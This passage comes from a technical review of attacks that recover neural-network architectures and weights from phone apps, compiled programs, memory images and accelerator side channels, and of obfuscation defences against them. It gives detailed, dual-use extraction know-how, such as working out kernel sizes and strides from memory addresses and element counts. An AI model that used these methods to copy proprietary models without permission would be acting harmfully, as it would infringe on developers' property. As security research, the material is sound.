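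This simple version works only if nothing between the two layers breaks the proportion, but most convolutions in phone models end with an activation function that can. A common one, ReLU6, replaces negative numbers with zero and anything above six with six. DynaMO therefore adds a dummy layer that reverses the scaling and then applies ReLU6 again. For instance, without scaling, ReLU6 would reduce a value of 10 to 6. If DynaMO has halved the value to 5, the first ReLU6 leaves it unchanged, the dummy layer doubles it to 10, and the second ReLU6 reduces it to 6.

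The model's output now depends on the dummy layers' calculations, so replacing one with a copying step changes the output. As a result, DLModelExplorer's test for dummies recognised only 0.5% of them. With up to 30 added layers per model, the tool correctly extracted 52.52% of the weight arrays and named 57.60% of the layers. Zhou and colleagues argue that a developer does not need to alter them all, because an attacker would not know which half of the weights was correct.

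DynaMO leaves the shapes of the genuine layers unchanged. A 3 × 3 filter is still 3 × 3 after DynaMO halves its weight values, and the filter count, stride, padding and feature-map shapes also stay the same. An attacker can therefore still read the kernel size and filter count from an array that counts as a failed extraction in the test. DynaMO conceals the true weight values and which layers are dummies, so an attacker might recover the settings of every genuine layer without knowing which layers belonged to the original design. The team did not measure how well an attacker could recover settings from a DynaMO-protected model.

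The drop in correctly named layers also overstates the protection in at least one case. The score divides the number of correct names by the number of layers the tool took to be genuine, which includes almost all the dummies once DynaMO is applied. On MobileNet, a common network for phones, the tool scored 96.77% before DynaMO and 49.18% after. Those percentages match 30 correct names out of 31 layers and 30 out of 61, so the tool probably named the genuine layers as well as before. On another model, PoseNet, dummies made up at most 42% of the layers but the tool failed to name 74%, so DynaMO must have disguised some of the genuine layers.

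DynaMO builds on ModelObfuscator and describes its own overhead as negligible by comparison. Together, the two increased running time by about 4% on a workstation and 1% on a Xiaomi phone, compared with unprotected models. Memory use rose by 28%, mostly because of ModelObfuscator. These tests used 20 extra layers, whereas the protection test used up to 30.

### Independent results and new defences in 2026

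Mingyi Zhou is the first author of the papers on REOM, ModelObfuscator and DynaMO. The main results on attacks and defences therefore came from overlapping teams testing their own tools, and the ModelObfuscator and DynaMO papers used the same ten models. The DynaMO paper tested its defence against an unmodified DLModelExplorer, not against an attacker who had adapted to DynaMO.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) partly checked the earlier results in *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning*. They ran DLModelExplorer on six image classifiers protected by ModelObfuscator, DynaMO and their own defence, KeyObf. The table compares the two sets of results. Both teams measured the added time on workstations, relative to the unprotected models.

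| Protection | Weights extracted, Zhou and colleagues | Weights extracted, Song and colleagues | Added time, Zhou and colleagues | Added time, Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelObfuscator | 98.76% | 97.76% | 3% | 61% |
| DynaMO | 52.52% | 51.60% | 4% | 86% |
| KeyObf | Not tested | 48.90% | Not tested | 88% |

The extraction rates agree to within about one percentage point, even though the models were different. This makes it more likely that DLModelExplorer works broadly as reported, at least on standard image networks. The new team also had a defence to promote, KeyObf, but KeyObf's small lead over DynaMO has little bearing on this agreement.

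The running times are very different, possibly because four of the six models were ResNets for very small photographs, so extra layers and disguised code may have taken up a larger share of the work. KeyObf slowed the ResNets by 105% to 125%, but MobileNetV2 by only 21%. A developer shouldn't assume that a slowdown of a few per cent is normal.

KeyObf uses DynaMO's method but keeps part of each correction out of the app. If a layer needs its values multiplied by four, the model might contain a factor of 0.2 and the user's encrypted credential a factor of 20. Without the credential, the library won't run the model, and an attacker who bypasses that check gets wrong answers. The split doesn't add any protection for the weights, since DLModelExplorer extracted 48.90% of them with or without it.

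An attacker can also try to guess the missing factors. In tests on one ResNet, a search restored most of the accuracy in all three attempts when there were ten factors, but in none when there were 88 or more. KeyObf can also write false output dimensions into the file, but as with ModelObfuscator, the library doesn't use them, and the real shapes still exist during a run.

Two other defences from 2026 change the layers that the device runs. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes VeilNN, which gives each user a different version of the model. It can add units to a layer, split one layer into two or merge separate layers. For example, it could split a layer with 64 outputs into two layers with 24 and 40 outputs, whose results the model joins. An attacker who recorded the shapes during a run would get those of that user's version, not those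 of the original design, but could still copy a working model.

VeilNN is mainly meant to stop an altered image that fools one phone from fooling others. Tsiatsikas and colleagues had found no defence against this kind of attack. At the recommended strengths, VeilNN stopped an average of 49.19% of these attacks from carrying over to another device, while the models' performance on their normal task changed by an average of 3.29%. The team also reported that VeilNN prevented direct extraction of the original model and made reconstruction from code less successful, but gave no figures for recovered layer settings such as kernel size or stride.

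*MirageNet* (2026) proposes a defence for devices that divide work between secure hardware and a graphics processor. The defence shuffles the input channels of each convolution and adds decoy filters, so an observer who counted the filters on the graphics processor should get too high a number. The kernel size should still be visible, because the method mixes real and random filters by addition and subtraction, which requires filters of the same size.

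The survey *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) points out that all such disguises have a limit, because a protected model must still compute the original function for an authorised user. The hidden parts must work together at some point during the run, and an attacker who can record that moment may learn something from it. The attacker may still not recover the original settings, since VeilNN's altered layers can give the same kind of answer without returning to their original shapes.

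According to the survey, recording a model on one's own phone is practical, while recording one on someone else's phone requires much more access. A thief who wants to copy a design needs only their own phone, so these studies reasonably assume that the attacker controls the device. Their reliance on TFLite is a bigger limitation. DLModelExplorer depends on knowing how TFLite's public code loads weights and names its functions, and as Huang and colleagues note, developers can use their own encryption and software instead. Developers can also use CustomDLCoder, a 2024 tool that replaces the model file with generated C or C++ code, so that an attacker has to find the layers inside a compiled program.

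## Tests on compiled programs and memory images

A developer who does not want to ship a readable model file can ship a compiled program instead. Deep-learning compilers such as TVM and Glow turn a trained network into machine code for a particular kind of processor, and the result runs without a separate description of the layers. Security researchers have written decompilers that work backwards from such programs to the network, and forensic researchers have developed a way to read networks from a computer's memory while they run.

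### What the compiler removes

A compiled program does not need the list of layer settings in a TFLite file, because the compiler writes the settings into the code itself. The kernel size becomes the number of times a loop repeats, and the stride becomes the distance between the memory addresses read for consecutive output values. The compiler may also merge a convolution with the activation function that follows it, and rearrange the weights so that the processor can load four or eight at once. If the developer also strips out the function names, an ordinary decompiler, which translates machine code into something like C, shows loops and multiplications but does not identify a convolution.

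A compiler can reorder the steps of a layer's computation, but it must preserve which inputs and weights go into each output value, or the network would give different answers. Someone who can run the program and record what it reads from memory can therefore work out what the layer does. *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) presents BTD, a decompiler built on this principle.

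### How BTD gets from memory addresses to layer settings

BTD first uses a small neural network, trained on programs with known layers, to predict from each function's instructions which operator it performs. BTD then runs the program once and connects two functions whenever one reads from the address where the other wrote its output. The input can be any image of the right format, even a meaningless one, because the compiled networks run all their layers on every image.

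For each convolution, BTD records how the program calculates an output value and reduces the record to a formula, which lists the inputs and weights the program multiplied and their memory addresses. A record of an entire convolution can be hundreds of gigabytes, so BTD analyses only one pass of the outermost loop, which is enough if that pass contains the full calculation of one output value.

The paper explains the next steps with a 2 × 2 filter on a 3 × 3 input. The formula for one output value has four products. Each number takes up four bytes, and the four inputs lie 0, 4, 12 and 16 bytes from the first one. The first two are adjacent and a gap follows, so the filter is two values wide, and BTD takes it to be 2 × 2. This filter covers four positions in each channel, and the formula has four inputs, so there is one input channel. The third input is the first one on the next row and lies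 12 bytes, or three values, after the start, so each input row is three values wide.

To find the padding, BTD compares the input the convolution reads with the previous layer's output. In the example, the previous layer produces a single value and the convolution reads a 3 × 3 grid, so the program must have added a ring of zeros in between. The padding is therefore (3 − 1) / 2 = 1, which the published paper misprints as (3 − 2) / 2 = 1.

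BTD calculates the number of filters from the size of the memory region that holds the weights. If a layer has 1,728 weights and each filter uses 27, there are 64 filters. BTD finds the stride last. It divides the size of the input region by the number of input channels and takes the square root to get the input height, calculates the output height the same way, and solves the output-size formula for the stride. In the example, a two-pixel filter on a padded input three pixels wide gives an output two pixels wide, so the stride must be one.

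These steps also recover a feature map's shape, which its element count alone does not determine. The formula for one output value gives the layer's number of input channels, and the region size then determines the height and width.

BTD's arithmetic takes some shortcuts. The square root gives the correct height only for square feature maps, so a 50 × 100 map would come out about 71 pixels high. Halving the padding assumes equal amounts on both sides, so a layer with one extra row of zeros at the bottom and none at the top would appear to have half a pixel on each. The stride formula also leaves out dilation. If a convolution's dimensions include a fraction, BTD treats it as an error and uses the shapes of the neighbouring layers instead. These shortcuts matter little for standard image classifiers, which mostly have square maps and no dilation.

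### BTD's results

Liu and colleagues tested BTD on 65 programs compiled from seven image networks and one text network, using eight versions of three compilers. BTD produced a correct description of the network for 59 programs. All six failures were ResNet18 programs compiled with TVM.

In three of the six programs, TVM had inserted a step that rearranged the input just before one convolution. The addresses no longer followed the expected pattern, and BTD got four dimensions wrong, which its error rules then corrected automatically. In the other three, BTD found every dimension but misread the order of about 73,000 weights in one convolution. BTD therefore recovered layer settings more reliably than the figure of 59 out of 65 suggests.

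The compilers' optimisations had merged and altered layers, so the team often could not compare the recovered settings directly with the originals. They rebuilt each image network, compiled it again and checked that it gave the same answers as the original program on 100 photographs. A dimension counted as wrong only if someone had to correct it before the answers matched. This test would miss a wrong setting that does not affect the output, such as the stride of a layer whose filter fits in only one position, but such an error would not matter to an attacker who wants a working copy.

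Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroDeX*, report a more serious problem, in the step that names the operators. They found that 57.9% of BTD's training data for TVM, and 18.3% of that for Glow, also appeared in its test data. Liu and colleagues had put the average accuracy of BTD's classifier at 98% or more for every network. When Li, Meng and colleagues removed the overlap and retrained the classifier, its average accuracy fell to between 55% and 80%, depending on the compiler version. On one program, a MobileNetV2, it named only 3% of the operators correctly.

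After Li and colleagues corrected the wrong names by hand, though, BTD recovered all the settings and every rebuilt network gave the right answers. The address arithmetic therefore works for these networks once something else has identified the convolutions. This part of the finding favours BTD, even though Li and colleagues were promoting a rival tool.

### What NeuroDeX adds

The decompiler NeuroDeX prompts a large language model with the code of each unidentified function to determine which operator it implements. Its developers mainly used GPT-4o, which needs no training on a particular compiler's output. On Glow programs, GPT-4.1 named at least 97% of the operators in three test networks, while the smaller GPT-4o mini named only 31% to 37%.

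TVM makes the shapes easy to find because each function it generates begins by checking that its arrays have the expected dimensions, so the program contains those dimensions as plain numbers. In one example, the function checks for an array of 1 × 28 × 28 × 28 × 4. TVM had split 112 channels into 28 groups of four to speed up the calculation, and NeuroDeX merges them again to get a 28 × 28 feature map with 112 channels. Glow's programs contain no such checks, so NeuroDeX measures how much memory each function reads, much as BTD does, and takes the kernel size from the lengths of the loops.

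Once the shapes and kernel size are known, NeuroDeX searches for a stride and padding that satisfy the output-size formula, starting with a stride of one and no padding and trying larger values until a combination fits. The result fits the shapes but may not be the layer's actual setting. For the earlier 5 × 5 image with a 3 × 3 output, NeuroDeX would choose a stride of one even if the true stride was two. For the layer with a 227-pixel input, it would choose no padding even if the true padding was one.

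This weakness did not show up in the tests. Li and colleagues report only a few wrong settings, all in other operators such as average pooling, and a wrong stride or padding in a convolution would normally have changed the rebuilt network's outputs. However, the test networks were well-known designs, in which ambiguous layers are rare, so the result is weaker evidence for unusual networks with large strides or very small feature maps.

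Several max-pooling window sizes can fit the same tensor shapes, so NeuroDeX records the layer's input and output values, then tries combinations of window size, stride and padding until one reproduces the recorded output exactly. DLModelExplorer uses a similar method to identify layers without weights in models on phones.

For average pooling, the window size can be worked out from a constant in the code. Averaging over a 7 × 7 window means dividing by 49, which the compiler writes as multiplication by 0.020408. NeuroDeX has the language model infer the window size from this constant, which caused one of its few errors. From 0.00591716, which is 1/169, the model inferred a 17-pixel window instead of a 13-pixel one.

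Li and colleagues tested NeuroDeX on 96 programs made from 12 networks:

| Group of programs | Number | Result after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| The six main image networks from BTD's tests, with the same compiler versions | 54 | Nearly identical networks |
| All 12 networks, with a newer version of TVM | 24 | Same answers as the original programs |
| Five networks compiled for ARM processors | 10 | Same answers as the original programs |
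| Four networks with weights stored as integers | 8 | Same top answer for 72% of images on average |

The exception in the first group was Inception compiled with Glow. The rebuilt network chose the same category as the compiled program for 96.4% of images but agreed fully with the original network, so the compiler probably introduced the difference. The integer networks scored lower because their weights were hard to convert back to floating-point numbers, and Li and colleagues do not attribute the lower score to wrong layer settings.

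NeuroDeX is not fully automatic, so its results after corrections depend partly on manual work. It named 99.22% of operators correctly in TVM programs and 97.62% in Glow programs, and someone had to fix half of the mistakes by inspecting the code.

### NeuroScope and unknown shapes

BTD and NeuroDeX both rely on the compiler generating separate code for each layer. According to *NEUROSCOPE* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2025), so do two other decompilers, DnD and NNReverse. DnD, an earlier tool by some of the same researchers, looks for nested loops and other patterns that particular compilers produce. It works on several types of processor, but Li and colleagues note that it was tested on only three small networks and performs poorly on optimised code. NNReverse trains a language model to recognise operators from their instructions.

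Many small devices have one general convolution function, which they run repeatedly with settings from a file in the manufacturer's own format. The function's code is the same for a 3 × 3 filter as for a 7 × 7 one, so studying the code does not reveal the kernel size.

NeuroScope therefore ignores most of the code and uses the values in memory. It finds where an operator's input and output are stored and copies each as a plain list, without its shape. A list of eight values might be a 4 × 2 grid or two 2 × 2 grids. Because the sizes are unknown, the tool cannot use the output-size formula. The weights are unknown too, so it cannot try every possible setting.

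Wu and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise each setting from an operator's inputs and outputs. They generated 100,000 artificial input-output pairs for each of 12 operators. One network predicted the operator type, and separate networks predicted the kernel size, filter count, stride and padding. The networks also received simple statistics, such as the average value, the ratio of the input and output lengths, and the number of zeros. Many zeros in the output suggest that an activation function has replaced the negative values. Without these statistics, the share of convolutions that the tool recognised fell from 99% to 83% on artificial data.

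The team tested the method on five networks and three devices, but could check convolution settings for only two of the networks, LeNet-5 (a small network for reading handwritten digits) and ResNet-18. Each ran on a board from NXP and another from Texas Instruments (TI). The table shows how often NeuroScope predicted each convolution setting correctly from a single recording.

| Setting | LeNet-5 on NXP | ResNet-18 on NXP | LeNet-5 on TI | ResNet-18 on TI |
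|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel size | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Filter count | 98.2% | 97.4% | 99.7% | 98.3% |
| Stride | 97.4% | 98.8% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Padding | 98.8% | 98.5% | 99.1% | 98.4% |

An accuracy of 98% per setting would still leave errors in a network with many layers. NeuroScope reduces them by running the program on ten different inputs and taking the most common prediction. With this vote, it recovered the whole architecture in 92% of trials for ResNet-18 on the NXP board, 99% for ResNet-18 on the TI board and 100% for LeNet-5 on both. All the remaining errors confused average pooling with max pooling, so the vote left none in the convolutions.

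Two more of the five networks process sequences and have no convolutions. The fifth came with NXP's software for a third board, and the team had no copy of its design to check the result against. They concluded that it was MobileNet v2 and used a public copy of that network to design image changes that would fool the one on the board. The largest changes reduced the board's accuracy to 23.0%, compared with 35.6% when the team designed them using a different network. This suggests that the recovered design was close to the real one, but does not confirm any particular stride or kernel size.

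NeuroScope's training data also covers only kernel sizes from one to seven, strides of one and two, and filter counts that are powers of two up to 256. This range excludes an 11 × 11 filter with a stride of four and the 512-filter layers in the standard ResNet-18. The paper does not explain how the tool got the ResNet-18 layers right. The accuracy figures are good evidence for common designs, but they may not hold for unusual ones.

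On devices with an accelerator, the method also requires software that can run the network on the ordinary processor instead. The accelerator runs several layers together, so an observer sees only the first layer's input and the last layer's output. Many manufacturers' software can use the ordinary processor as a fallback, and Wu and colleagues made the device do so. NeuroScope in its current form does not work with software that lacks this fallback, such as Nvidia's TensorRT on its Jetson boards. It does not recover weights on any device.

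### Reading shapes from a memory image

An investigator may need to examine a network that has changed since its release. For example, a self-driving car that misreads a road sign may have kept learning after it left the factory, so the manufacturer's copy may differ from the network that made the mistake. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool called AiP that recovers such a network from a memory image, a snapshot of everything in the computer's memory.

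AiP works on networks that run inside TensorFlow or PyTorch, which keep the layer descriptions that compilation would remove. Both libraries record each tensor's shape, type and the address of its values, so AiP can read the shapes instead of inferring them. In one example, the first layer of a MobileNetV1 has a weight tensor of shape 3 × 3 × 3 × 32. In TensorFlow's order, this is 32 filters, each 3 × 3 over three channels, with 864 weights in total.

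The right records are hard to find. The values are often in the graphics processor's memory, stored as long runs of numbers with no markers between tensors. AiP finds the boundaries by following addresses from the records in main memory. It also has to discard tensors that the program no longer uses but has not yet overwritten. One memory image of a large ResNet contained 849 of these, all with plausible shapes.

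Oygenblik and colleagues tested AiP on five networks in three versions each of TensorFlow and PyTorch, 30 cases in all. AiP recovered every layer and every weight in all 30, in times ranging from just over a minute to almost six hours. The paper does not score stride or padding separately, but the recovered networks were exactly as accurate as the originals on test data, which would be very unlikely if those settings were wrong.

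AiP's perfect score and BTD's lower one come from different tasks. AiP reads descriptions that the software already stores, while BTD has to reconstruct them. AiP's result depends on a complete memory image and on an ordinary, undisguised copy of TensorFlow or PyTorch. Secure hardware that prevents anyone from taking the image protects the network from AiP, but encrypting the model file does not, because the software has to decrypt the network to run it.

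### What shapes and weights still lack

Even a complete set of shapes and weights may not be enough to run a network. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone whose developers had modified a public object detector. AiP recovered 34 layers and 9.3 million weights from the drone's memory, but an investigator could not run the result because some layers were of types that standard software does not include, and the recovered data did not include what those layers did with their weights.

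Likewise, an attacker can read the kernel size and filter count from a 3 × 3 × 3 × 32 weight tensor only if they know that the layer is an ordinary convolution. In a custom layer, the dimensions could mean something else. Recovered shapes and weights also don't include the image preprocessing steps or the external software that the network needs.

Zen, the team's newer tool, looks for the missing code in the same memory image. Python programs keep their functions in memory in a partly translated form, and Zen collects the ones that belong to the network's layers. It then compares the network with a library of public designs, picks the closest and adds the developers' changes. Zen matched the drone's network to YoloV5, a public object detector, and found nine new classes of code, eight new functions and three altered ones.

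In tests on 21 networks, including language models such as Llama 3, Zen correctly identified the public design behind each one, even when developers had changed as much as 83.3% of it. Zen uses that design's software environment to run the recovered network, so the method depends on the network having been adapted from a public design rather than built from scratch.

### Obfuscating compiled networks

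A developer can run a compiled network through an obfuscator, which makes machine code harder to follow without changing what it does. Liu and colleagues expect scrambled code to make operators harder for BTD to recognise, and rearranged data to disrupt its address patterns. Li and colleagues expect obfuscation to hinder NeuroDeX too, since a language model cannot identify an operator from unreadable code. They note that deep-learning compilers have no built-in obfuscation, and that adding it might slow the network down. Neither team tested its tool on an obfuscated program.

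NeuroScope should be harder to stop in this way. Wu and colleagues argue that obfuscation does not change an operator's input and output values, which are all their prediction networks use. Obfuscation could still hide where an operator starts and where its data is, both of which the tool has to find first. Wu and colleagues did not test this either. They suggest that a manufacturer could also remove the connections and software functions that let outsiders monitor a running program, but they list several ways a determined attacker might restore that access.

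Compiler optimisations give some idea of what obfuscation might achieve, because they also merge operators and rearrange data. When Li and colleagues retested BTD's classifier, full optimisation lowered the share of correctly named operators from 80% to 70% for one version of TVM, from 64% to 58% for another and from 61% to 55% for a third. Optimisation also makes programs run faster, but the protection it gives is weak. NeuroDeX still named between 89% and 100% of the operators in each optimised program.

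Rearranging the weights protected the layer settings even less. TVM had reordered the weights in 34 of the convolutions that BTD analysed, and BTD worked out the new order in 33. In the other, it failed to recover the weights but still found the right dimensions. The only change that led BTD to wrong dimensions was the extra step that TVM inserted before a convolution in ResNet18, and BTD could correct the errors because the shapes of the neighbouring layers were still readable. An obfuscator that aimed to hide kernel sizes and strides would have to disguise the neighbouring layers as well.

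## Memory traces from neural-network accelerators

Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018), in *Reverse Engineering Convolutional Neural Networks Through Side-Channel Information Leaks*, showed that an attacker who sees only encrypted memory traffic can use the addresses to narrow a network's architecture to a short list. The addresses remain visible even though the attacker cannot read the values, layer descriptions or code. The attacker can feed images to an accelerator and record its traffic with main memory, which shows the address and time of each access and whether it is a read or a write. The only shape the attacker knows at the start is that of the input images.

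### How addresses become element counts

The accelerators in this kind of study run one layer at a time. The chip reads a feature map and weights, calculates the layer's output and writes it to main memory, then reads it back as the input to the next layer. A read from an address that the chip recently wrote to therefore marks the start of a new layer. These reads also show how the layers are connected. If a layer reads data that two earlier layers wrote, two paths through the network meet there.

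The pattern of reads and writes also shows which type of data each memory region holds. The chip reads weights but never writes them, so any region that it only reads must hold weights. It writes each output feature map and reads it again later. The attacker counts the distinct addresses in each region rather than counting reads, because the chip has little on-chip memory and may fetch the same input several times. If the attacker knows the number format, this count gives the number of elements in every tensor.

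Fully connected layers are easy to identify because they have one weight for each pair of input and output, so the number of weights equals the number of inputs times the number of outputs. The first such layer in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 9,216 inputs, 4,096 outputs and 37,748,736 weights. A convolutional layer has far fewer weights than this product because it uses each weight at many positions.

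For a convolution with square filters and feature maps, the counts give three equations:

input count = input width² × input channels

weight count = kernel size² × input channels × filters

output count = output width² × filters

The output-size formula from the section on tensor shapes adds a fourth equation. The attacker solves the equations for the first layer, whose input shape is known, and tries each possible output shape as the input to the second layer. There are more unknowns than equations, and pooling adds two more unknowns, the window and its stride, if the chip applies it before writing the output.

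The attacker can discard candidates whose number of multiplications does not fit the layer's measured running time. A layer that needs four times as many multiplications should take about four times as long, provided the chip spends most of its time on arithmetic rather than waiting for memory.

### AlexNet's second layer

AlexNet's second layer receives a 27 × 27 feature map with 96 channels. It applies 256 filters, each 5 × 5, and then a pooling step, which leaves a 13 × 13 map with 256 channels. An attacker watching the memory would count 614,400 weights and 43,264 output values.

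With 96 input channels, 614,400 weights could form square filters of ten different sizes, from 1 × 1 to 80 × 80. Only five of these sizes also divide the 43,264 output values into a square grid for each filter. Three of the five are 20 × 20 or larger and would need more padding than the width of the filter to turn a map 27 pixels wide into one 52, 104 or 208 pixels wide. The remaining two options, 256 filters of 5 × 5 with a 13 × 13 × 256 output and 64 filters of 10 × 10 with a 26 × 26 × 64 output, are both in the table that Hua and colleagues published.

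Timing does not separate these two well, because the real layer needs about 448 million multiplications and the 10 × 10 version needs about 415 million, only 7% fewer. Timing better distinguishes the real layer from a third possibility, a 5 × 5 filter with a stride of two and padding of one, which gives a 13 × 13 output without pooling and has the same counts. This version needs only 104 million multiplications and should finish in about a quarter of the time, which is presumably why it is not in the table.

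These are all the options that Hua and colleagues found for AlexNet's five convolution layers, with letters added to tell them apart:

| Layer | Input | Filters | Stride, padding | Pooling window, stride | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 227 × 227 × 3 | 96 of 11 × 11 | 4, 1 | 3, 2 | 27 × 27 × 96 |
| 1b | 227 × 227 × 3 | 96 of 11 × 11 | 4, 2 | 4, 2 | 27 × 27 × 96 |
| 2a | 27 × 27 × 96 | 256 of 5 × 5 | 1, 2 | 3, 2 | 13 × 13 × 256 |
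| 2b | 27 × 27 × 96 | 64 of 10 × 10 | 1, 4 | None | 26 × 26 × 64 |
| 3a | 13 × 13 × 256 | 384 of 3 × 3 | 1, 1 | None | 13 × 13 × 384 |
| 3b | 26 × 26 × 64 | 384 of 6 × 6 | 2, 2 | None | 13 × 13 × 384 |
| 4 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 384 of 3 × 3 | 1, 1 | None | 13 × 13 × 384 |
| 5a | 13 × 13 × 384 | 256 of 3 × 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 6 × 6 × 256 |
| 5b | 13 × 13 × 384 | 64 of 6 × 6 | 1, 2 | None | 12 × 12 × 64 |
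| 5c | 13 × 13 × 384 | 1,024 of 3 × 3 | 2, 0 | 2, 2 | 3 × 3 × 1,024 |
| 5d | 13 × 13 × 384 | 1,024 of 3 × 3 | 2, 0 | 4, 1 | 3 × 3 × 1,024 |
| 5e | 13 × 13 × 384 | 1,024 of 3 × 3 | 2, 1 | 3, 2 | 3 × 3 × 1,024 |
| 5f | 13 × 13 × 384 | 576 of 2 × 2 | 1, 0 | 3, 3 | 4 × 4 × 576 |

The third layer's input must match the second layer's output, so 3a can only follow 2a, and 3b can only follow 2b. Both versions of the third layer have 884,736 weights and need the same number of multiplications, so the third layer doesn't help distinguish 2a from 2b. The first layer has two options, the second and third together have two, the fourth has one and the fifth has six, which gives 24 possible networks.

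The figure of 24 networks is inexact. Options 5c, 5d and 5e would each need 3,538,944 weights, four times as many as the real fifth layer, so either the published table contains an error or the check on weights was loose. Without these three options there would be 12 networks. The count may also leave out some networks, because padding of zero fits option 1a, the earlier 227-pixel example, as well as padding of one does. AlexNet's first layer is usually described as having no padding.

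### Choosing between the candidates

Hua and colleagues trained all 24 networks and compared their top-1 accuracy on test images, which ranged from 46.5% to 58.8%. The original AlexNet seems to have scored 57.3%, behind three of the others.

If so, an attacker who picked the most accurate network would have picked the wrong one. That may not matter to a thief who wants a good design and has the data and computing power to train it, but it matters a great deal to an attacker who wants the architecture as a first step towards recovering the victim's weights. The weights of a 5 × 5 layer cannot usefully be loaded into a 10 × 10 one.

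Training many candidates takes a lot of computation, but weak ones can often be identified early in training. For SqueezeNet, a compact classifier from 2016, the team trained each of nine candidates for only three passes through the training images, compared with around 70 in the original work. The candidates' accuracy already differed considerably.

### Nine candidates or 329

SqueezeNet consists mostly of eight "fire modules". In each, a 1 × 1 convolution feeds two parallel convolutions, and the network joins their outputs along the channel axis. Three shortcuts also carry data past some layers. The memory trace shows these connections, because the chip reads one output twice for the parallel convolutions and reads two older outputs when it adds a shortcut's data back in. This assumes that the chip handles the addition as a separate step, as the software libraries Caffe and TensorFlow do.

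Hua and colleagues found nine possible settings for SqueezeNet's first convolution, 12 for the fire modules and two for the last convolution. These combine into 329 valid networks. The team then assumed that all the fire modules have the same structure. Only one setting for the module and one for the last convolution fit this assumption, which left nine networks, one for each setting of the first convolution.

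The team took this as an example of how the number of candidates need not grow exponentially with the number of layers. For SqueezeNet, however, most of the reduction comes from the assumption, which the memory trace cannot confirm. The assumption is a sensible first guess because designers do reuse modules. But if a company had modified the published design, for example by changing the kernel size in one module, the true design would be among the 329 candidates but not among the nine. The attacker could not detect this from the trace, because all nine would still fit it.

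AlexNet's list also depends on assumptions about what a normal layer looks like. A first layer with 24 filters of 22 × 22, a stride of four, padding of four and no pooling has 34,848 weights and 69,984 outputs, the same numbers as the real one, and needs only 4% fewer multiplications. It is not in the table, so some further rule must have excluded it. Excluding it is reasonable because hardly anyone would build such a layer, but doing so relies on knowledge of how people design networks.

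Attackers can easily learn the regularities in layer sizes. In *NeuroPlug*, which proposes a defence, Shrivastava and Sarangi (2024) examined current networks and found that most layer sizes are a square number multiplied by another number, which is usually smaller in the first few layers. They assume that attackers will use such regularities to shorten their lists of candidates.

### Counting reads inside the chip

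A second group of accelerators leaks more information to an attacker with deeper access. Weerasena and Mishra (2023), in *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators*, studied chips made of many small processing elements, each with a small memory. The elements pass inputs to their neighbours so that the chip does not have to fetch the same value repeatedly. How often it fetches a new value depends on the layer's hyperparameters.

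Their attacker watches the traffic between these elements and the chip's shared buffer and counts the reads and writes in each clock cycle. The attacker also needs to know how many elements the chip has, how it assigns work to them, and the shape of the first layer's input. This is a much stronger position than watching main memory. Weerasena and Mishra suggest that someone in the supply chain could hide monitoring circuits in the chip, or that an attacker could probe its wiring or use compromised firmware.

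In weight stationary, one of the two designs they studied, each element keeps a weight until it has finished with it. Their worked example is again AlexNet's second layer, on a chip with four rows of 12 elements. The chip reads each weight only once, so the total of 614,400 weights gives the same list of possible filter sizes as before. In the first cycle, the chip reads 40 weights and ten inputs and shares the inputs among the rows, so ten elements are active in each of the four rows. Since the chip loads only complete filter rows, a filter up to ten pixels wide must have a width that divides ten, which removes 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 from the list.

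The second cycle gives the stride. The chip reads only two new inputs, and the rest come from neighbouring elements. If the filters are 5 × 5, each row of elements holds weights from two channels, so each channel gets one new input and the filter has moved one pixel. If they were 2 × 2, each row would have space for six channels, and two new inputs would mean a stride of a third of a pixel. Filters of 10 × 10 and larger would need a stride of two. The pattern of reads starts again after 27 cycles, so the output must be 27 pixels wide. A 10 × 10 filter with a stride of two would need 17.5 pixels of padding on each side to reach that width, which leaves only the 5 × 5 filter.

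The attacker here also sees the number of values the convolution produces before pooling, which is not visible in main memory. The convolution produces 186,624 values, and a separate unit pools them down to 43,264 before they leave the chip. With 64 filters, 186,624 values would form a map 54 pixels wide, twice the width of the input. This additional count would therefore have ruled out the 10 × 10 option that Hua and colleagues could not exclude.

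In the other design, called output stationary, each element works on one output value until that value is complete. The number of weights the chip reads before the first output appears therefore equals the number of weights in one filter. AlexNet's first layer has 363 weights per filter and three input channels, so the filter must be 11 × 11. The distance between the addresses of the first two weights gives the stride, which is four.

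Weerasena and Mishra tested LeNet, AlexNet, VGG-16 (a deeper classifier from 2014 with mostly 3 × 3 filters) and YOLOv2, an object detector. They simulated three sizes of each design and ran every combination ten times. The method always produced a single candidate, which was correct. They compare this with the earlier study, which left 24 candidates for AlexNet and six for LeNet. The comparison shows how much the extra access helps, but not which method of analysis is better, because the two attacks use signals from different wires on different kinds of chip.

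The single answer for AlexNet's first layer also depends on the method's output-size formula, which leaves out rounding. With padding of one, the formula gives a width of 55.5, which the method rejects as impossible, although real software would round it down to 55. The method gave the right answer because the AlexNet in the test had no padding. It would still have returned a padding of zero if the same network had used padding of one.

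The pooling step has a similar gap. With a stride of two, two-pixel and three-pixel windows both reduce a width of 55 to 27, but the two-pixel window does so only after rounding, so the method would always select three. The method also assumes that pooling layers have no padding and gives priority to small windows with little overlap. These are good guesses for standard networks, but the results are unique partly because of the method's rules. A test on networks with less usual settings would have been more informative than ten runs of a simulation without random noise.

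### Chips that skip zeros

This arithmetic fails on accelerators that save time and memory by moving only non-zero values. Activation functions leave many zeros in feature maps, and designers can also prune a network by setting unimportant weights to zero. An attacker who counted the values in such a trace would get a number that depends on the image and is usually too low.

Skipping zeros itself leaks information, however. Hua and colleagues showed that an attacker who sees only a chip's writes can learn something about the weights from the number of non-zero values written. HuffDuff, a later attack by Dingqing Yang and colleagues, uses the same kind of count to find filter sizes.

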